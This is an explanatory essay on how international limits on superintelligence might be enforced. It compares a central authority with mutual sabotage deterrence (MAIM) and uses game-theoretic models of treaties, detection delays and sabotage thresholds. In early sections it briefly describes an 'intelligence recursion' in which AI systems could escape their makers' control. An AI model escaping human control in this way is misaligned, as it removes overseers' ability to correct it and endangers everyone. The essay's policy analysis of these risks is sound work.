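# Enforcing Limits on AI: One International Authority or Mutual Sabotage Between States

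## What has to be enforced, and by whom

An international limit on AI is a rule that no one in any country may build a certain kind of AI system. Enforcing it means stopping any state that builds such a system or lets a company on its territory build one. Most proposed limits concern superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the work that could lead to it. Some people want to restrict only that work, while others want a worldwide halt to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

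Nobody knows whether or when superintelligence will arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened a good deal since then. Many people now expect AI to match the most competent humans within a decade, and a few say it already does.

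### One state's project, every state's risk

Why should a government care what another country's engineers are training? Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that it has reason to fear the project whether the project goes well or badly. (The three are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI.)

A state that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it could speed up every kind of weapons research at once. Possible results include sensors that locate hidden nuclear submarines, methods for finding mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Any of these would weaken the protection that other great powers now get from their nuclear arsenals. The state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

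A state could lose control of its AI through what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no humans involved and each generation designs the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, nominally the labour of a million researchers. Their argument requires far less, since even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They think a recursion run at full speed would probably escape its makers' control, though this is a judgement that nobody has tested experimentally. An escaped system might not stay inside the borders of the country that built it.

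A cautious government would presumably not try, but some governments are less cautious than others. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues connect this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious of them decides for everyone.

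Some experts doubt that a rival's success would be so threatening. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Even if they are right, a loss of control would be just as bad.

Inside a country, a legislature can forbid a dangerous activity and the police can shut it down. States have no government above them, so each looks after its own security and cannot count on help. So although regulation can sometimes stop competitors from racing to the bottom on safety, Rendall and colleagues observe that this is hard beyond the borders of a sovereign state. No international body today has coercive power over AI development.

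### Rule, verification, decision, coercion

Enforcing a treaty involves four jobs, which people often confuse and which different actors could do. One example is a ceiling on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Somebody has to make the rule by setting the number and defining what counts towards it. Somebody has to verify compliance by gathering and judging evidence, such as inspectors' counts of the chips in a data centre or satellite images of an undeclared one. Somebody with the standing to do so then has to decide whether the evidence shows that a state has broken the rule. Finally, somebody has to coerce the violator into stopping, through sanctions, cutting off its supply of chips, sabotage or force.

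Any one of these can fail while the rest work. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, object that under a voluntary moratorium on AI development without verification, each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They also object that some states would break their word if they faced no threat of force. Better inspectors would calm the fear of secret work, but they would not stop a state that cheats openly. An enforcer with plenty of force but no inspectors might strike the wrong building.

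*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, similarly separates monitoring from evaluation, and both from enforcement. It calls on governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. This would consist of the ability to "monitor, evaluate, and, if necessary, enforce" restrictions.

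Deciding what to do about a suspected violation is the easiest job to overlook, because flagrant cases take no time to decide, but many cases would be less clear. A hall full of AI chips might be training a forbidden model or answering consumers' questions, and confirming that the hall exists does not settle what should happen to it. An international body might settle it by a vote. If each rival judges for itself, a project is in danger of sabotage as soon as any one of them finds the risk unacceptable. The most nervous rival then decides for all of them, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious builder decides.

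### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Ideally, states keep to the limit because they expect to be coerced if they don't, and nobody has to carry out the coercion. This is deterrence, which *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, defines as preventing someone from taking an action that they might want to take. A warning against starting a training run is an example. Compelling someone means making them do something they might not want to do, such as dismantling a finished data centre. A demand to halt a training run already in progress could count as either. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of attacks made in anticipation of a threat, makes this point about demands to halt anything already under way.

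Deterrence can work by denial, which makes an attempt fail, or by punishment, which leaves the attempt possible but penalises it. If a government expects foreign hackers to corrupt its training run so that the finished model performs badly, it has little reason to pay for the run. Under punishment, the government could finish its model, but it would face sanctions, or attacks on things it values that have nothing to do with AI. A missile that destroys a data centre serves both purposes, because it prevents the model from being completed and deprives the owner of a great many chips.

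Scholars disagree about how much the word "deterrence" covers. In the narrowest usage, it means only military threats. A wider usage adds economic sanctions, diplomatic exclusion and the loss of standing among other states, which the historian Paul Schroeder credits with restraining European powers in the nineteenth century. A still wider usage includes rewards. Mazarr and colleagues cite American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, which threaten a state with consequences if it pursues a bomb and offer it benefits and assurances if it doesn't. They grant that "dissuasion" would accurately describe this combination, but they use "deterrence" by default.

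Under any of these definitions, whether a threat works depends on how the threatened state sees the harms and risks of defying it, compared with those of its other options. A government convinced that falling behind in AI means ruin may go ahead even if it fully believes the threat. The RAND study's vocabulary applies to AI projects, but its findings about what works may not, because it concerns invasions of American allies.

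### Preventive and pre-emptive action

A state that does not trust deterrence may act before the harm arrives, either pre-emptively or preventively. It acts pre-emptively when it believes an attack is imminent and sees an advantage in striking first. It acts preventively when it expects a threat later and thinks it is better to fight sooner, usually because the balance of power is shifting against it.

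The standard example of pre-emption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which began the Six-Day War and was meant to forestall a coordinated assault by Israel's neighbours. According to RAND, it may be the only unambiguous case in the last century. Preventive attacks are more common, though still infrequent. They include Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, although American and British officials called the invasion pre-emption. Great powers have also considered preventive strikes and held back, as the United States did in the early 1960s after seriously weighing an attack on China's nuclear programme.

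The hard part of deciding on a pre-emptive strike is judging whether the enemy intends to use forces it already has. For a preventive strike, a government has to forecast what its rival will be able to do years from now, and such forecasts can be wrong. German leaders went to war in 1914 partly because they believed Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, but they had overestimated how fast the Russian economy was growing.

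Sabotage of an AI project would nearly always be preventive, because it would respond to what the project's owner, or the model itself, might do later rather than to an imminent attack. Some cases are harder to classify. Israel saw Iraq's Osirak reactor as a distant threat that it could stop only by striking at once, because the opportunity was closing. A rival government might see an intelligence recursion the same way if it believed that catastrophe was still months away but that its last chance to prevent it was this week.

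Under international law, a truly pre-emptive attack counts as self-defence, but a preventive one usually does not, which makes it more politically damaging to launch. A state that bombed a foreign data centre on its own judgement would therefore start from the weaker legal position.

### Why chips and data centres are the point of control

Whoever enforces a limit on AI can monitor and restrict computing hardware much more easily than algorithms or data, which can cross a border as computer files. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher note, and few companies can make them. A large share of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in large data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared ones. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium, which gave governments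 a way to control nuclear weapons, because both are hard to produce, possible to track, and closely tied to how powerful the end product is. In the analyses they cite, the correlation between the computing power that went into a model and its scores on standard tests is over 95%. A government that can find the chips can count them, refuse to sell more of them, or cut their power.

This may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. There would then be far less for anyone to see or switch off.

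### Two answers and a mixture

If someone in a town starts putting up a building that could collapse onto the whole street, a police force can forbid the work and send officers to clear the site. In a town without police, the neighbours can warn that any of them will pull the building down. Or the town could hire an inspector everyone trusts and leave the demolition to the neighbours.

The police force corresponds to a central authority, an international body that can itself decide to coerce a state that breaks a limit on AI and can have the decision carried out. The best-known forerunner is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

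The neighbours' threats correspond to mutual sabotage deterrence, in which each state holds back because it expects its rivals would disable a threatening AI project. This needs no treaty or common judge. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a version in March 2025 called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

In a hybrid design, inspectors from an international body verify compliance and states enforce it. MIRI has drafted a treaty along these lines. This design overlaps with mutual sabotage, since Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

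## How agreements hold with and without an outside enforcer

If two states agree not to build a superintelligence and no outside authority enforces the agreement, each will keep its word only while it gains more from doing so than from breaking it. Economists call this a self-enforcing agreement. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) writes that a party ends the agreement when its immediate gain from stopping is larger than the expected present value of continuing. Each party judges this for itself. Telser opens a book chapter of the same title with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith when it goes against his interest.

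The alternative is third-party enforcement, in which an outside actor punishes a breach, as a court does with a contract. Most international agreements have no such enforcer, and states keep many of them anyway, so a ban on superintelligence would not necessarily fail without one. Its prospects depend more on whether it resembles the agreements that survive without an enforcer.

### A game with no referee

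The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used to ask when selfish actors will cooperate without a central authority. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither knows what the other will choose. Applied to AI, two states each decide whether to keep a limit or break it. With Axelrod's payoffs, state A gets these points:

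| | State B keeps the limit | State B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the limit** | 3 | 0 |
| **State A breaks it** | 5 | 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by breaking the limit (5 points instead of 3 if B keeps it, or 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it). B is in the same position, so both break it and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

That is the result if they play once. If they expect to face each other repeatedly, a government that breaches today can lose points later, which Axelrod describes as the future casting a shadow back on the present. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, d, which is the value of a point in the next round as a fraction of a point now. It is below 1 because governments are impatient and the relationship might end. If d is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and a point in the round after that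 is worth 0.81. One point every round forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 points, and three points every round forever is worth 30.

Suppose each state keeps the limit until the other breaks it once, then never keeps it again, a rule Axelrod calls permanent retaliation. A state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 in the first round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. It gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points each round, so it gains nothing overall by cheating as long as the later rounds together carry at least half the weight of the whole future. Their share of the weight is d, so restraint holds if d is at least 0.5. For other payoffs, the minimum d is the gain from cheating once divided by the gap between the best payoff and the punishment, which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1).

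Even a government that cares only half as much about the next round as about this one would meet this condition. But under permanent retaliation, a single misunderstanding would end cooperation for ever. A gentler rule is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments. It also won when he reran the first one with a 1% chance that a player would misread any given move, although a single mistake could set off a long run of alternating retaliation.

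The drawback of forgiveness is that a state facing tit for tat can cheat, accept one round of punishment and cheat again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Earning 3 every round by complying is worth more only if the discount factor d is more than two thirds.

Cooperation also breaks down if both players know when the game will end. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because there is no future cooperation to lose. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

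### When cheating goes unseen

So far each state has detected a breach immediately. Suppose instead that a secret project stays hidden for four rounds. The cheater gains 2 points in each of those rounds and loses 2 points in every round after that. Restraint still holds only if the losing rounds carry at least half the total weight of all rounds. Their share is now d⁴, so d must be at least about 0.84.

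A leader who has a one-in-five chance of losing office each round, and who doesn't care what happens after leaving office, has a discount factor (d) of at most 0.8. That leader would keep a limit if rivals noticed breaches at once, but would break it if they took four rounds to notice. A leader with a d of 0.9 would keep the limit if breaches stayed hidden for six rounds, but not if they stayed hidden for seven.

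Axelrod drew the same lesson for arms control. In his view, an agreement can be stable only if the parties can detect violations before they add up to a gain that the victim's retaliation can't cancel. If detection comes too late, the cheater may enjoy its advantage for too long, or the advantage may grow until the victim can no longer retaliate. The figure of 0.84 reflects only the first of these dangers.

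### Treaties that are small or shallow

A limit on AI would need more than two parties, and the more there are, the more tempting it is to let the others do the work. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties on shared natural resources, which no third party can enforce. Nobody can force a country to join such a treaty, and members can withdraw. If the other countries cooperate, each one gains more by free-riding than by cooperating too. In both of Barrett's models, treaties do little to improve on no cooperation at all when many countries share the resource.

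A toy case, much simpler than either of his models, shows how this happens. A hundred countries can each cut their pollution. Each cut gives every country 1 point, including the country that makes it, but that country also loses 2.5 points. No country will cut alone, because it would lose more than it gained. If three countries cut together, each gains 3 points and loses 2.5, which leaves it half a point ahead. If one of them left, the other two would stop cutting, because each would gain only 2 points and still lose 2.5, so all three stay. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it gets 3 points by staying out and would get only 1.5 by joining (4 points minus 2.5). The treaty stays at three members, although full cooperation would have given each of the hundred countries 97.5 points.

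If the burden of a cut rises to 99.5 points, all hundred countries will sign, because if any of them leaves the rest will stop cutting, but each gains only half a point. The stable treaty shrinks from every country to only a few as the potential gain grows.

AI is an easier case than pollution in one way, since few countries could train a frontier model and an effective treaty might need only a handful of members. It is harder in another way, because a single country that stays out of a ban on superintelligence could defeat the ban's purpose, whereas one that stays out of a pollution treaty does a little damage. A limit on AI would therefore need to deal with states that never sign as well as those that sign and cheat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, and warns that trade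 restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy.

His 1994 paper also shows a weakness in permanent retaliation. One of its two models is a repeated game in which the agreement must be "renegotiation-proof", which means roughly that after a breach the parties would not all prefer to drop the punishment and start again. Permanent retaliation fails this test because it gives both states 1 point a round after a breach, when both could get 3 by cooperating again. A state that expects to be forgiven has much less to fear from cheating, so the minimum of 0.5 is probably too low even for states that detect breaches at once.

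### Why a good record of compliance proves little

Governments mostly comply with the treaties they sign despite little enforcement, and some scholars of international law conclude that enforcement hardly matters. They blame most breaches on vague wording, on governments that lack the means to comply, or on economic and social changes that nobody controlled. They recommend openness, technical help and better ways of settling disputes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call these scholars the managerial school and think a selection effect has misled them.

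In their analogy, a school board member who supports cuts to music teaching goes to concerts and counts the wrong notes. She finds no more of them in the district that has cut its rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She hasn't considered that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break.

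Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. On this measure, several well-known arms control agreements were shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at the existing level, when the United States was building none and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those it had started. The treaty from the second round allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. States gave up little to comply with these agreements, so their good record is little evidence of how they would behave under a treaty that required more.

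Deeper treaties need heavier punishment. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated game in which two countries start with tariffs of 100% and the discount factor is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a cheater faces two rounds of retaliation. As the cuts get bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the retaliation has to last longer. Even endless retaliation cannot support a cut of more than 37.19%. These figures depend on the game's assumptions, but the reason for the limit is general. The punishment has to take at least as much from the violator as it could gain by cheating. A punishment that matches the harm done to the victim may be fairer, but it does not deter if the violator gains more than the victim loses.

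States did promise something difficult in the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. According to arms control scholars cited by Downs and colleagues, it was the most ambitious arms control agreement ever written and also the one with the most violations. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers came close to 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000. The United States failed to detect most of the Japanese breaches, and domestic politics hindered its response to those it knew about.

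For more than twenty years, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. From 1978, governments required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Port officials could check for the tanks and detain any ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school regards this as a model of its approach. Downs and colleagues agree that greater openness was critical, but argue that the power to bar or detain ships was too. The two depended on each other, since officials could detain a ship only because they could see what it lacked.

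Some deep agreements have held without provisions for punishment. The treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms reduction all made real cuts. Downs and colleagues accept that such treaties exist, but they doubt that these three were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept building weapons was collapsing. This is plausible, though it makes their theory harder to refute. They present their cases of cheating as counterexamples to the managerial school rather than as typical. Still, a ban on superintelligence would be very deep for any government that would otherwise race to build one, so general statistics on compliance give little reason to expect that the ban would hold.

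### What an outside enforcer changes

A state that has fallen behind its rival may have no useful response if the rival breaches an agreement. An outside enforcer with its own means can still punish the breach.

A third party, such as a common inspectorate, can also pool information, even if it has no power to punish. One government may notice missing chips while another notices unusual demand for electricity, and neither has proof by itself. If combining the two observations cuts the time to detect a violation from four rounds to one, the minimum d falls from 0.84 to 0.5.

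An enforcer still needs a reason to act, since punishing a powerful state is costly and dangerous. *Sustaining Cooperation*, by the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky, models an enforcer whose reason is his own stake in the group's cooperation. Ordinary members choose how much to contribute to the common good. The enforcer also benefits from their contributions and can hurt a member who shirks, but only by harming himself as well. If he lets a shirker off, everybody permanently stops contributing, so he punishes to keep the benefits of cooperation.

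When punishment is effective enough, the best arrangement in this model is for the enforcer to punish the offender once, as hard as he is willing to, and for everybody to cooperate again in the next round. The rest of the group keeps cooperating because their cooperation is the enforcer's reward. If they withdrew it to punish the offender as well, the enforcer would have less reason to do his job.

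If an enforcer gets 3 points a round while restraint lasts and 1 point a round after it collapses, and d is 0.9, it will give up as many as 18 points to punish a cheater when doing so restores restraint in the next round. It will give up less than 11 if the other states first suspend cooperation for five rounds in protest.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky define an enforcer's effectiveness as how much he can hurt an offender for a given burden and risk to himself, counting everything from the investigation to the punishment. They find that punishment by a less effective enforcer works best when the group also ostracises the offender, or when the offender contributes more than everyone else for a period. If punishment is very ineffective, the group is better off without an enforcer. The effectiveness an enforcer needs to be worthwhile is lower when members are patient and the group is large. The states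 at the frontier of AI are few, and some have nuclear weapons, so the case for a specialised enforcer is weaker among them than among the citizens of a large country.

Agreements with an outside enforcer are less vulnerable to mistakes. If a group relies on everyone withdrawing cooperation after a breach, one accidental breach can end the agreement. With an enforcer, collapse takes two errors, an accidental breach and a failure to punish it. If each error happens one time in a hundred, the chance of collapse is roughly one in a hundred without an enforcer and one in ten thousand with one.

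The enforcer also needs a reason to leave innocent states alone, because a threat deters cheating only to the extent that complying makes punishment less likely. Suppose an enforcer takes 20 points from every cheater and from one in four compliant states. Complying then saves a state only 15 points on average, and it would save nothing if the enforcer punished everybody. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the fear of a general collapse can restrain an abusive enforcer just as it motivates a lazy one, provided that members can see abuse as easily as a failure to punish. Restraining an enforcer strong enough to ignore the members is a harder problem.

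### A prize that ends the game

Axelrod assumes that no player can eliminate the other or leave the game. He thought this reasonable for the great powers of 1984, and even encouraging, since they could be quite certain of dealing with each other year after year. A decisive strategic advantage would break that assumption, because a state that gained one would not have to fear retaliation.

Suppose that in the game, breaking the limit brings a chance, q, of a permanent win, which arrives in the next round and is then worth 100 points. A cheater that fails to win gets 1 point a round from then on, as before. Let d be 0.9, and suppose rivals detect the breach at once.

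Keeping the limit is worth 30 points, the value of an endless series of 3s. Breaking it with no chance of a win is worth 14 points, which is 5 now plus an endless series of 1s worth 10 when it starts next round, or 9 today. Keeping the limit is therefore better by 16 points. A win would replace the series of 1s with a prize worth 100, a gain of 90 next round, or 81 today. If q is the chance of a win, breaking the limit is better when 81q is more than 16, which means q is above about 0.20. A government would therefore break the limit even if it thought the odds were almost four to one against a win.

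Concealment makes restraint harder to sustain. If the project stays hidden for four rounds, the cheater collects 5 points in each, and the win comes only afterward, restraint fails once q exceeds about 0.11.

Patience removes the temptation to cheat in the ordinary game, but it hardly helps here because the prize also lasts forever. At a d of 0.9, a prize of 100 points is worth the same as 10 points a round forever. Suppose the two states become so patient that only the long-run average matters to them. Restraint gives 3 points a round. Cheating gives 10 points a round with probability q and 1 otherwise, so its average exceeds 3 once q is more than two ninths, or about 0.22. With a permanent prize of this size, even unlimited patience raises the threshold only from 0.20 to 0.22.

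Punishment after the event has a similar weakness, since it reaches only the cheaters that lose. If a government thinks it has an even chance of winning, breaking the limit is worth 54.5 points to it, against 30 for keeping it. To close the gap by punishing failed attempts, the other states would have to take about 54 points from a loser whose remaining future is worth only 10. The states have already used the worst punishment the game allows, which is to stop cooperating for ever. An outside enforcer could add to that punishment, but it too would have to act before the cheater wins, because a state with a decisive advantage could presumably defy the enforcer.

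Fear, like greed, can lead a government to break the limit. Even a government that would be content with the limit might break it because it expects its rival to do so and would lose everything by coming second. Neither side can make a believable promise to comply. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and count it among the causes of war.

The figures for q and the prize are invented, and nobody knows what values a real government would use. If Fearon is right that states could protect their nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, the win would not be permanent and the ordinary repeated game would apply. But governments act on what they believe, so an agreement can fail because they believe the prize is decisive, even if they are wrong.

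### What would restore restraint

One remedy is to make the prize less attractive. A government with an even chance of success would keep the limit if it valued the prize at 45 points or less, instead of 100. It might value the prize that little if it came to think that it would probably lose control of the system, or that it would have to share the benefits. Downs and colleagues stress punishment, but they grant that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They add that nobody knows much about how to cause such changes deliberately.

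States could also make restraint more rewarding, for instance by sharing the gains from permitted AI among those that comply. The rewards would need to be very generous. With an even chance of a win worth 100, restraint would have to yield about 5.5 points a round instead of 3, which is more than a cheater gets from a successful breach in the ordinary game.

The remaining remedy is to stop the project before it succeeds. Suppose a project would certainly win if left alone, and a state whose project is stopped goes back to 1 point a round. With d at 0.9, restraint holds if others would stop slightly more than four projects in five. If the project has only an even chance of winning, they need to stop slightly more than three in five. These thresholds are the same whether a rival or an international authority stops the project, as long as the would-be cheater expects it to happen in time.

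## How mutual sabotage is meant to deter

A rival state threatened by a superintelligence project usually has the strongest reason to stop it in time, and MAIM relies on that rival to do so. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks says he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD, or mutual assured destruction. Under MAD, each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

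Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. Large AI projects are also easy to disrupt, so states will disrupt any that seem likely to produce a superintelligence. Since every government can foresee this, none will try to build one.

### From fear to sabotage

A superintelligence either stays under its owner's control or escapes it, so the first two claims together cover every project that succeeds. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, makes this argument. Rival governments could therefore disagree about whether anyone can control such a system and still all want to stop the project. Promises of good behaviour would not reassure them much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that an American promise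 to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia.

The threat of domination depends on how far ahead the leader gets. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote and could probably steal a leading model. A commenter replying to their essay accepts that states would have less reason to sabotage each other if they were confident the gap would stay small. But even a short lead could matter a great deal once AI speeds up AI research. With the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues consider, six months would bring as much progress as five years did before. This is why they single out the intelligence recursion as a project worth stopping under MAIM.

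Hendrycks and Khoja describe frontier AI projects as easy to disrupt. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Disruption is the most disputed step in the argument, because critics doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state.

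A government also has to act on its fear. Wildeford and Delaney think it might fail to recognise how close its rival is, or might prefer the risk of domination to the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake. They also expect governments to come to see sabotage of these projects as self-defence. They argue that norms have shifted as far before, since many people in 1930 would have found MAD absurd.

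### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues order the possible responses from mildest to most violent. A state can start with espionage to find out what its rival is building. It can then covertly sabotage the project, which they compare to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. If secrecy is too limiting, the state can turn to overt cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes on facilities such as data centres, though they think such strikes are probably unnecessary. The most violent response is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

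Starting with a mild response gives the rival a chance to back down. It also shows the attacker whether stronger action is needed, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. Hendrycks and Khoja see mild responses as a way to warn a rival that it has crossed a line when talks have failed to make this clear.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. If the threat works as they hope, states will spy on each other's projects but never need to attack them.

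### A default with no treaty

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the threat of mutual sabotage is already the default situation between the great powers. No agreement is needed, because each state has the ability and the incentive to sabotage the others. Governments only need to recognise the position they are in. Barnett and Scher agree that threats of sabotage may arise by default, but add that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it.

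So far, the claim describes states' incentives better than their behaviour. In the podcast, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China was paying attention to the idea yet. In April 2025, MIRI asked why nobody could observe any threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. More than a year later, Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, saw the United States and China still racing, with neither willing to slow down. MAIM does not seem to be restraining anyone much at the moment, perhaps because neither country yet believes that the other is close to superintelligence.

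Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both a prediction that states will threaten one another's most dangerous projects whatever anyone advises, and a recommendation that they organise these threats, because otherwise each will strike whenever it gets frightened. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The scheme's main attraction is that it works without an agreement, but this is true only of its least stable version.

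### Keeping AI projects vulnerable

States had to maintain nuclear deterrence too. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles so that neither could strike first and then block the retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data centres, and want states to agree not to harden them against attack. Even a rumour of a fortified project could frighten a rival into acting early.

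*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason for this rule. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. But the leading state would give up a lot by following the rule. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also favors more resilient AI infrastructure, to discourage conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint.

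States also need to know in advance how their rivals would escalate their response to a threatening project, so that they are less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their cyber capabilities so that they have less need for physical strikes. Critics think sabotage could still lead to war by mistake.

Deterrence doesn't work against a group that doesn't respond to threats. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to track advanced chips and prevent smuggling, so that terrorists and reckless regimes can't collect enough chips to run a dangerous project.

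Proponents of mutual sabotage recommend building large data centres in remote places. During the Cold War, the superpowers put missile silos far from big cities so that an attack on the silos would kill fewer people. An attack on an isolated data centre would also do less harm to the public, giving the state attacked less cause to retaliate. But if the data centre shares a power supply with a city, damage to that supply would affect the city too.

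Finally, rivals need a way to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots for consumers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory. They speculate that AI systems might eventually do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, to protect its secrets.

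This upkeep is meant to be temporary, as Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off a superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify better.

### Differences from nuclear deterrence

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the nuclear case into a formula. A first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, which is worth V to the attacker. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. Launching the strike costs I in either case. Striking pays only if

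V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose π is 0.1, D is 1,000 and I is 0. The attacker then has to value success at more than 9,000. If retaliation would do twice as much damage, this threshold rises to 18,000, so deterrence is stronger when war would be more destructive.

The same paper also models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which the size of the disaster doesn't affect whether a state races or waits. Waiting makes a state no safer, because its rival may cause the disaster anyway. MAIM might make waiting safer, because a state that can disable its rival's project doesn't have to trust the rival to wait too.

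Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works mainly by denial, because rivals stop the project before its owner can benefit, whereas mutual assured destruction (MAD) threatens to punish an attack after it has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja call this denial preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though under the usual legal distinction most of it would be preventive, because no attack would be imminent.

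They argue that objections based on MAD often miss this difference. A nuclear power retaliates only after a first strike, so it needs weapons that can survive one, whereas a saboteur acts first and doesn't need them. Sabotage can also deter without anyone knowing who carried it out, because the prospect of failure is enough.

Some of MAD's other advantages are harder to do without. Wildeford and Delaney point to its clear red line, the visibility of an incoming attack, the near certainty that retaliation would succeed, and both sides' understanding of all this. Denial arguably needs a high success rate even more than retaliation does. A nuclear strike that reaches half its targets can still ruin a country, but sabotage that stops only half of all superintelligence projects lets the other half continue.

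### How likely sabotage must be

Suppose a government values a superintelligence at 100, expects to lose 20 if a rival disables its project, and values the status quo at 0. Let p be the chance that someone stops the project. Trying to build it is then worth

100 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 100 − 120p

This is below 0 only if p is above 100/120, or about 0.83. The threat deters a government that expects rivals to stop more than five projects in six.

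For other values, take the prize minus the value of holding back, and divide by the prize plus the loss:

| | Prize | Loss if disabled | Value of holding back | Chance of being stopped must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.83 |
| **Bigger prize** | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 0.98 |
| **Heavier loss** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
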